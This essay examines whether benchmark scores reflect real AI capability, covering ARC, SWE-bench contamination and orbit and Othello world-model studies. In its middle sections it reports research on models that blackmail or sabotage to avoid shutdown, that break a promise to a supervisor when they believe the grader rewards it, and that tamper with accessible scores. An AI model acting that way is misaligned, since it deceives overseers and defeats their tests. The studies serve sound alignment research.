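The gain is whatever moves a system's score on this benchmark without changing the broader capability, such as luck, familiarity with the format or a shortcut. Suppose that capability and gain are independent and normally distributed around zero, and that capability has a variance of 1. Then the best estimate of a system's capability is:

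expected capability = score × 1 / (1 + variance of the gain)

If the gain has a variance of 0.25, a system that scores 2 has an expected capability of 2/1.25, or 1.6. If optimisation raises that variance to 4, a system with the same score has an expected capability of 2/5, or 0.4.

| Variance of the gain | Expected capability at a score of 2 | Chance that the higher-scoring of two systems is more capable |
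|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 85% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 65% |

Training for the test distorts comparisons between systems because some gain more from it than others. If it raised every score by the same amount, people would overestimate all the systems, but the ranking would stay the same and they would still pick the right one.

In this model, a higher score always implies a higher expected capability, which is too optimistic if a few systems have very large gains. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how likely extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are. Under what the paper calls the weak form of Goodhart's law, optimising the measure further eventually stops helping the goal, while under the strong form it harms the goal.

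For example, suppose the gain normally has a variance of 0.25, but 1 system in 100 has seen the answers and therefore scores 5 points higher. A system that scores 2 still has an expected capability of about 1.6. A system that scores 5 has almost certainly seen the answers, and its expected capability is close to 0, so a buyer who picks the highest score will end up with an average system.

The earlier calculation with pass rates changes in a similar way. When 30% of systems had the ability and 5% of the others passed anyway, the probability that a passing system had the ability was 0.89. If optimisation raises the pass rate of incapable systems to 0.6, then out of 1,000 systems, 420 of the 700 incapable ones pass, along with 285 of the 300 capable ones. The probability falls to 285/705, or about 0.40, which is not much higher than the initial 0.3.

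This assumes that the incapable systems stayed incapable. If the same training gave half of them the real ability, 650 of the 1,000 systems would be capable, and the probability that a passing system was capable would be about 0.75. So we need to know what the systems learned from optimisation to work out how it affects a benchmark.

### Practising on ARC-like puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its first two benchmarks to prevent memorisation. Each puzzle differed from the others and from anything on the web, and official scores came from puzzles that developers could not see. But the foundation believes that frontier models overfitted to both benchmarks by learning the whole family of puzzles.

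*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could bring this about. A model generates new puzzles in the ARC style and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough for most of the hidden test puzzles to resemble ones the model has practised. Keeping the test puzzles secret therefore gives little protection if they are of the same kind as the public ones.

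The foundation's published evidence comes from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. A model receives ARC puzzles as grids of whole numbers, each standing for a colour. The prompt did not mention ARC or say which number meant which colour, but in its reasoning the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta.

This is strong evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC data. It is much weaker evidence of practice on millions of similar puzzles, since a model could learn the colour code from the public puzzles and what people have written about them. The foundation states the rest as a belief and doesn't say whether the overfitting was intentional. It also doesn't estimate how many points the practice added.

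Some competition entrants openly trained on synthetic puzzles. NVIDIA's NVARC team won in 2025 by combining such puzzles with test-time training. Its small 4-billion-parameter model scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. This kind of practice evidently helps, but the score was still far below the 85% needed for the grand prize.

The foundation thinks the high scores that frontier models later achieved on the two benchmarks correctly reflected the arrival of models that reason before they answer, which soon made coding tools much more useful. The models could have become both better at reasoning and more familiar with ARC puzzles, and a single percentage combines the two. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, with games that most models had not practised, the best of them scored below 1%. Part of that drop came from the harness, so it doesn't measure the effect of practice either.

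### Fixing bugs in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, shows what can happen to a test after most of the industry adopts it. The model gets a description of a real problem in a Python project and the code from before the repair, but not the tests used to check its fix. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an older one and kept 500.

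METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the best models solved 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified problems in early 2025. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting the score that month and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

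Many of the remaining problems were faulty. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The review found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

That 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Near that score, a developer who wants more points needs a model that can guess or remember what the tests require. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since the score measures programming skill reasonably well at 40% but much less well at 85%.

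The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because companies already train models on the public code that the problems come from.

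OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and the same thing happened faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company audited these tasks too, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. If that estimate is right, the top score must include passes on some broken tasks. Some had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

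METR examined whether code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified is good enough to use. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR counted 68% approval as a full score. A model with 34% of its patches approved would get 50%.

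After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the projects. Some of these were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke something else or did not fix the problem.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

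If optimisation had caused the gap, we would expect it to grow as scores rose. METR estimates that it grew by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at their release, the estimate was only 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in one of the three projects the gap shrank. The study provides good evidence that the benchmark overstated how useful the models' code was, but little evidence that competition for high scores made this worse.

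### Training against a test of conduct

In a more direct experiment, Anthropic trained models for a test and then checked whether the improvement extended beyond it. The test placed models in fictional scenarios where they had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, for example to avoid being shut down. A score on such a test is supposed to show how a model will behave elsewhere. This is different from showing an ability in the usual sense, because any of these models could have refrained, but it involves the same step from a narrow result to a broad claim.

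Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, began with versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved in 22% of the scenarios. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for the assistant's behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%.

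But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky because a developer who uses it loses a test that could detect bad behaviour and gets little in return. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

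Other training did carry over. In one data set, the user, not the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. A model trained on about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this material did as well on the original test as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did better on the audits. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

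Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers can't fully explain why these methods work, and their audits cover a limited range of situations. Still, in their comparison, different training produced similar scores on the test but different results outside it.

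### When general ability is the cheapest route

The success of the advice data supports an objection to Kalaitzidis. If a benchmark or training programme is varied enough, the easiest way to do well may be to acquire the general ability. Suppose each shortcut takes one unit of training effort and works for one type of task, while a general method takes 50 units and works for all of them. Shortcuts take less effort for 10 types of task, but for 1,000 types the general method takes a twentieth of the effort, so training should favour it.

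BERT's results on natural language inference are consistent with this. It relied on word overlap when few training examples contradicted that rule, and largely stopped after McCoy and colleagues added examples that did. Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety had a small effect. When they added tools and more complicated instructions to ordinary training conversations, the model's behavior in the test scenarios improved faster, even though the tools had no use in those conversations.

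At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. OpenAI reports that the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains they had not been trained on. This is again evidence about conduct. The best example for ability is mathematics, where successors of models that had done well on competition problems proved long-standing conjectures.

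The argument depends on no other strategy working on all the tasks while using even fewer resources. In reinforcement learning there may be one. Every task comes with a grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers, so a model could learn to work out which answers the grader scores highly.

### Pleasing the grader

A model that follows its grader's preferences behaves the same as one that follows its developers' preferences when those preferences agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed. They wrote thousands of fictitious articles, memos and other documents, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and the developer preferred single ones. The other copy's documents said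 the reverse.

If both copies tend to follow the grader, they will write different code. Højmark and colleagues measure this difference with the formula

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂)

Here R₁ is how often the model chooses a given option when it believes the grader prefers it, R₂ is how often it does so when it believes the grader prefers the opposite, and logit(R) is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive gap means that the model favours what it believes the grader prefers. To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the developer or users. The method mostly identified the party each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader on three of four tests.

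They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

One result concerned the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using it.

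| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 on the logit scale. The late version would have looked very honest to anyone who tested it only after it had come to treat honesty as the way to earn the reward.

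These findings do not show that the late version was bad at programming. To pass a grader that runs the code, a model has to write code that works, at least in the tests. But it may put less effort into anything the grader does not check. This could be one reason maintainers rejected code that had passed. METR did not test that explanation, though, and the models may simply not have known the projects' conventions.

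*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes similar behaviour in four controlled environments. Models learned to overstate their confidence in their answers, copy text that an automatic metric rewarded, or change a score they had access to. In some cases their ordinary performance score stayed the same or rose while they used the hidden shortcut more often.

More varied training may not reduce reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that variety makes it more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

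Training on a wider variety of tasks might encourage reward-seeking because it reduces how often a narrow trick is rewarded. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 attempts, divided evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds, it can do so in only 10. A model that tries to work out what the grader will reward can benefit in all 10,000 attempts in both cases, and so can a model with real general ability. Variety therefore favours both over narrow tricks, but does not by itself favour general ability over grader-pleasing. Højmark and colleagues add that a model which predicts its grader correctly gets a high reward, so training does not correct it.

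Varied training therefore works well against shortcuts like BERT's and makes a claim of broad ability more believable. It helps much less when the claim is about how a system behaves, or when a grader checks only part of what people need from the work.

### When the target changes

In all these cases people could still say what they had wanted the score to measure, but Kalaitzidis thinks they can lose that knowledge too. Under Goodhart's law, the goal stays the same while the measure stops tracking it. In what Kalaitzidis calls circularity, success on the benchmark gradually changes people's idea of the capability, as they keep the parts that are easy to test and forget the rest. Developers then build systems to fit the reduced idea, and the success of those systems seems to confirm it. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for classifications that help bring about what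 they describe.

Circularity would be harder to detect than an ordinary Goodhart failure. METR could compare test results with maintainers' judgement because maintainers have their own idea of good code. If everyone came to define good code as code that passes the tests, there would be no independent standard to compare the results with.

If the goal of mathematics is understanding, a solved problem is only a sign of it. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign, because the person who did it usually had to develop new ideas and could explain them to others. If an AI system produces a correct proof that nobody has worked through, human understanding may be much the same as before. This is an ordinary Goodhart failure as long as mathematicians remember the original goal and can tell the difference between understanding and solved problems. It would become circularity if universities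 and funding bodies began to define progress in mathematics as the number of problems solved.

A proof by AI can also add to understanding if people study it and learn from a new construction, such as the one in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Knowing that a statement is true is useful even before anyone can explain why.

Kalaitzidis offers no measurements to show that circularity is common, and the history of the benchmarks discussed here partly contradicts the claim that researchers in a field cannot see the limits of their own tests. OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks after auditing them. The ARC Prize Foundation has repeatedly replaced its tests while keeping the same basic definition of intelligence. But METR suggests how circularity could arise in software. As agents write and review more code, maintainers may change their standards, and agents' code could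 then become acceptable without getting better.

Such a change need not be harmful, since people often revise a concept because they have learned something. Biologists stopped classifying whales as fish because grouping them with other mammals is more informative. Maintainers might stop insisting on short functions after finding that agents can maintain long ones without introducing more errors. But if they accept long functions only because they no longer have time to read them, the errors will still occur, and the word "acceptable" will be less useful.

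The difference is whether the new definition still predicts what people cared about under the old one. One could check whether later faults in code become more frequent or take longer to repair, and whether people can use the ideas in a mathematical proof to solve other problems.

The same check applies to the learning theories that Kalaitzidis wants benchmarks to respect. If "autonomous learning" comes to mean learning a video game in few trials, a factory that buys such a system may find that it can't cope when the machines change, and the new definition will have misled the buyer. Ecological psychology requires a learner to move around in a real environment. If a system copes just as well without doing so, dropping that requirement is a reasonable correction to the theory.

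## What it means to be only approximately capable

Kalaitzidis calls a system behaviourally approximate if its outputs under test conditions look like those of a capable system but it lacks the mechanism the capability requires. In ordinary speech, "only approximately capable" can mean three different things. Take, for example, converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, where the textbook method is to subtract 32 and multiply by 5/9.

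Clara converts Fahrenheit to Celsius by subtracting 30 and halving the result. At 50°F she gets the right answer, 10°C, and at 70°F she is only about one degree off. Her method works for weather temperatures but fails outside that range. For boiling water, at 212°F, she gets 91°C instead of 100°C.

To convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, David adds 40, multiplies by 5/9 and subtracts 40 again. His process differs from the textbook's, but he gets the exact answer at every temperature because the two formulas are algebraically equivalent.

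Emma uses the textbook method but slips in one calculation out of ten, so she is less reliable than someone who never slips.

A tester can catch Clara by asking about boiling water, and Emma by asking enough questions. But no number of answers from David could show that he doesn't use the textbook method, so the tester would have to watch him work.

People who rely on these three would also need different precautions. Emma can do each calculation twice. Clara will get 91 every time, so people who rely on her need to know where her method stops working. People who rely on David need no precautions, unless somebody claimed that he uses the textbook method.

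Kalaitzidis defines approximate systems by their process, as if they were all like David, but warns that they will fail like Clara, matching a capable system on the benchmark and diverging from it elsewhere. They may often fail this way, but the definition doesn't imply it. To find out whether they do, researchers need cases where they know the right process.

### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed very accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between each planet and the sun, and his laws also applied to many other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a neural network that can predict orbits as well as Kepler has also learned Newton's laws.

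Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had a star and up to ten planets, and the network had to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

Newton's law gives the strength of the pull between a planet and its star:

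F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) to predict this force. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated systems. A planet's orbit contains almost no information about its mass, because a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path around a much heavier star. To make up for this, they included two true force values from each system in the test set. Finally, they used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions.

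They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three of the five left out distance, and none contained both masses and the distance. By contrast, when Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, it predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions.

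The strange formulas are probably not laws the network computes. Symbolic regression always returns the best formula it can find, and if the network's predictions are poor, that formula will look like nonsense. But the results show that the network had no single rule for force that it applied everywhere.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test of whether a network has learned a particular world model, which here means an account of the states something can be in. The test relies on the assumptions a learner uses to predict new cases, called its inductive bias. Every learner needs such assumptions because a few examples never settle what to predict in other cases. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should base its assumptions on masses, positions and velocities.

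One example is a network that learns to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the list of earlier moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares.

1. The researchers choose the world model they want to test for. In Othello, the state is the arrangement of discs on the board.
2. They create 100 small data sets in which the answer depends only on the state. For each data set, they assign 0 or 1 at random to every board.
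3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each data set.
4. They give every copy the same new lists of moves and record its predictions.
5. They compare predictions for pairs of lists. Two lists with the moves in a different order can lead to the same board, and a network that keeps track of the board should give both the same answer. If the boards differ, its answers should often differ too.

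This gives two scores:

R = probability of the same prediction when the state is the same

D = 1 − probability of the same prediction when the states differ

Both scores are necessary, because a network that always predicts 1 would have a perfect R but a D of 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Since they assigned the answers at random, the scores measure whether the network treats boards consistently, not whether its answers are correct. For planets, whose states vary continuously, they compare the similarity of the network's predictions with the similarity of predictions from a method that is given the true state.

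The network for planets did badly on this test, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. In Othello, the transformer's top-ranked move was legal about 90% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. A transformer of the same design that had not been trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not made the transformer more likely to use the board in a new task.

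The networks had learned something closer to the set of legal moves than to the board itself. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards as alike. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, its version often had some discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Knowing the legal moves was enough for the original training, which had rewarded only the prediction of the next move.

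To see whether the difference mattered in practice, they gave five types of network three new tasks, such as deciding which colour had more discs on the board. Networks with better probe scores generally did better on these tasks. Five types is a small sample, but the result is direct evidence that a network's process can help predict its performance on untested tasks.

The probe's main limitation is that researchers have to specify a world model in advance. A poor score for Newtonian mechanics doesn't show what the network uses instead.

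### Kepler's model or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the planet network's failure to three causes in how Vafa and colleagues had set up the training.

The first was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had recovered only a rough map of space. On this map a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud, so the network could hardly calculate a distance, let alone a force that depends on the distance squared.

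In a simpler one-dimensional problem, they measured how the quality of the map depended on the amount of training data D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

R² is 1 when the map is perfect. According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, adding more data eventually helped very little and a larger internal representation didn't help, but reducing the number of bins helped a lot.

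Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem but lets small errors in the predicted positions build up, so the simulated planet may fall into the star or fly away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits better than the version with bins.

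It still didn't use Newton's method until they changed how many earlier positions it could see. They tested for each method by checking how well a weighted sum of the network's internal values could reproduce the force or the measurements of the ellipse. The table gives the approximate R² for each.

| Positions the network can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
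| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network did something like fitting an ellipse to the whole path and continuing the curve. With two, it computed the force. One can see why from the standard approximation for the next position:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The network already has the current and previous positions, so it only needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. It could hardly predict well without computing something equivalent to the force. Liu and colleagues also gave every star the same mass, which made the problem easier than the original. Their method shows that the force can be read out of the network, which is weaker than showing that the network would apply Newton's law in a new task.

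Fitting an ellipse works here because Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so each simulated orbit really was an ellipse. A network that uses Kepler's method is like David as long as there is only one star. If a second star passed nearby, the path would no longer be an ellipse and the network would fail like Clara, but a calculation based on forces could account for the second star. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian networks will do better in unfamiliar conditions.

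These findings give mixed support to Kalaitzidis's idea of a fixed ceiling. More data helped little, but changing the training set-up was enough for transformers to learn Newtonian mechanics. Someone who had seen only the first study might have wrongly concluded that transformers cannot learn it.

The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian network, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between them by prediction error would have picked the network that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian network because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two positions. Researchers looking for an unknown law would not know how many positions it needs.

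### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for a similar gap in commercial models. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles that resemble those of the first ARC benchmark but are simpler. In both, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new one. Each ConceptARC puzzle is about one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

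Beger and colleagues asked three models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to state the rule as well as give the answer. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or incorrect. They compared the models' answers and rules with those that people had given in an earlier study.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. The models received each colour as an arbitrary digit, and Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by colour digit, and remove the first two. This rule happened to fit the examples, but it could easily fail with other colours.

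With text input, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for humans. When o3 could also run Python code, it solved 75.6%. The next table shows the rules behind the correct answers, with code available to all three models.

| | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
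| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Humans | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for humans. Without code, the figure for o3 was almost 32%. An incorrect rule can lead to a correct answer by luck. In one puzzle, only two answers were plausible, so even an unrelated rule would be right about half the time.

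The difference between o3 and humans is less certain than it looks, because Beger and colleagues could not classify almost a fifth of the human rules. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. If we leave them out, it is 9%. People mentioned objects and shapes more often in their rules, while the models mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often, which suggests that the difference is at least partly real. But the people saw coloured pictures, so they had no digits to exploit, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same shortcuts with text.

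When the models received pictures instead of text, they solved far fewer puzzles. The share for o3 fell to 5.6% without code and 29.2% with it. But with code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and solved only 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly in the wrong place. In this case, a benchmark score would have underestimated how well they had grasped the rules.

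The rule a model states may not be how it got its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the answer in more than 90% of the cases they examined, but a model could still have found the answer another way and then written a rule to fit it. Each model also attempted 48 puzzles three times, and its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so it is misleading to speak of a single way that a model solves a particular puzzle.

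All three models date from 2025, and the October 2026 revision adds no newer ones to the analysis of rules. It does report a small test of GPT-5.2 on the first two ARC benchmarks, in which Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". Across two runs, the model's score on the first benchmark fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the second, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits. That is reasonable, although the symbols may simply be harder to read. GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its score on the first benchmark, so most of what it could do there did not depend on the digits. These results don't show how the models of late 2026 solve such puzzles.

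### Does a capable process have to be human?

One objection comes from functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, whatever the system is made of. If two systems would behave the same way under all conditions, a functionalist can ask how their capabilities could differ. David can convert temperatures, and it would be odd to say that he can only approximately do so.

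Kalaitzidis accuses Dupoux and colleagues of relying on functionalism when they propose to judge learning by its results. But the assumption that equal outputs imply equal capability is closer to behaviourism. Functionalists also care about how a system's internal states affect one another, so they can agree with Block that a machine which looks up every reply isn't intelligent.

The functionalist objection seems right for most claims about what a system can do. It is weaker when the claim is about a process, such as learning from one's own mistakes.

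A related objection is that it is unfair to expect machines to work as people do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a bias they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it differs from a human's. Their counterexample is a model that has learned a general method for addition, but not the one people use. They consider this model competent, unlike a model with a giant table of memorised sums, which couldn't add numbers missing from the table. On their view, competence depends on how general and flexible a process is, not on how closely it resembles the human one.

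By this standard, some of the unintended rules in Beger and colleagues' study are much worse than others. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which worked there but would fail with slightly different shapes. In a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini checked whether a cell touched a black area that reached the border of the grid. For a closed outline, being cut off from the border is very close to what "inside" means, so this rule may well generalise. The study counts both rules as unintended, although Claude's is like Clara's method and Gemini's is more like David's.

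Beger and colleagues wanted to know whether models use the same concepts as people, which matters if models and people have to work together and explain themselves to each other. They do not regard unintended rules as wrong. Their 27% is a good answer to their question, but it probably overstates how many of o3's correct answers relied on rules that would fail elsewhere.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against concluding too much from failures. In one study they discuss, people did better than language models at judging sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that a single test doesn't establish a capacity or rule it out.

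Some people reply that human thinking is the right standard for machines because it is the only clear example we have. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they object to making every feature of human thinking a requirement. If the definition of an ability includes the way brains physically work, no computer can have that ability, and experiments become pointless. Kalaitzidis's ecological requirement has the same problem. If learning by definition means moving around in a real environment, we don't need a benchmark to know that a text-based system can't learn.

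Process still matters because it helps predict what a system will do in conditions nobody has tested. Once we know that Clara subtracts 30 and halves the result, we can predict that she will be wrong about boiling water. Similarly, in the Othello experiment, networks that made better use of the board also did better on new tasks. The process doesn't have to be human for this reason to hold. This is compatible with Millière and Rathkopf's argument, since a general process is one that keeps working when conditions change.

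A single network can also contain the right mechanism for a task alongside others. Millière and Rathkopf describe transformers that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers found that such a network could already contain a general method while its memorised answers still interfered with it. Its test score improved only after the memorised answers had faded.

### The idea of a structural ceiling

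Kalaitzidis argues that approximate systems are a sign of a structural ceiling, a limit on what a research approach can achieve or even recognise as an achievement. Researchers choose their problems, methods and tests based on the same assumptions, so when a system fails, they respond with more data or longer training. Neither can help if the assumptions are the problem. Kalaitzidis suggests that autonomous learning, genuine reasoning and adaptive models of the world may stay out of reach for this reason.

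This involves two claims: that there is a limit, and that researchers who share the assumptions can't see it. The research on orbits is evidence against the second. Vafa and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer, then used fine-tuning, also an ordinary method, to find a weakness that wasn't apparent from its excellent predictions. Liu and colleagues identified several causes the following year, and neither group had to abandon the usual way of building AI.

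Limits of the first kind do exist. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that a transformer cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of steps if it has to answer immediately, in a single pass through the network. It can solve more of them if it can write down intermediate steps and read them back.

Kalaitzidis's most specific claim about a limit is that a network with fixed weights and no recurrence "cannot instantiate real-time feedback coupling". The argument seems to be:

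1. In feedback coupling, a system's action changes its surroundings, and their response changes what the system does next.
2. Nothing inside a network with fixed weights and no recurrence changes from one step to the next.
3. So the response of the surroundings can't change what the network does next.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because what a network does also depends on its input. A thermostat has a fixed rule, such as turning the heating on below 19°C, but what it does next still depends on the temperature of the room, and the heating changes that temperature. This is a standard example of the feedback loops that Wiener studied.

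A thermostat doesn't learn, however. Learning requires feedback to leave something behind that improves later behaviour. In a model with fixed weights, this can only be the context, so how much a model can learn this way is an empirical question.

### Learning with fixed weights

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues compared learning through context with learning through weights. They gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings. In one setting it fixed bugs in a single software project, and in another it took measurements in a simulated laboratory. Tasks in the same setting had a lot in common, so experience with one could help with the next. They scored the model on each task before it could learn anything from that task.

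| What the model kept from earlier tasks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Its attempts and their results, in its context | 49.4% |
| The same, plus changes to its weights by reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

The second row is for the best of four ways of choosing what to keep. The model improved by more than 20 percentage points with fixed weights, and changing the weights as well added only about 2 more. It had no teacher and no examples from anyone else, so it must have learned from its own attempts and their results. The agents in *Learning on the Job*, which kept written rules in an external memory, improved with feedback in a similar way.

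Mirtaheri and colleagues found that after this experience the model looked things up less often, presumably because it had already learned its surroundings, but also that it often failed to inspect the task or check its work. Reinforcement learning partly corrected these failures. So a model can learn facts about its surroundings through context and still use them carelessly, and changing its weights may be a better way to improve its habits.

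Context also has a maximum length, so old and new experience must share limited space, and reading a long record takes computing power every time. If somebody clears the record, the model loses what it learned. These limits could matter a great deal for a system that has to keep learning for years. But they affect how much a system can retain and how well it uses what it retains, while Kalaitzidis claimed that the feedback loop could not exist at all.

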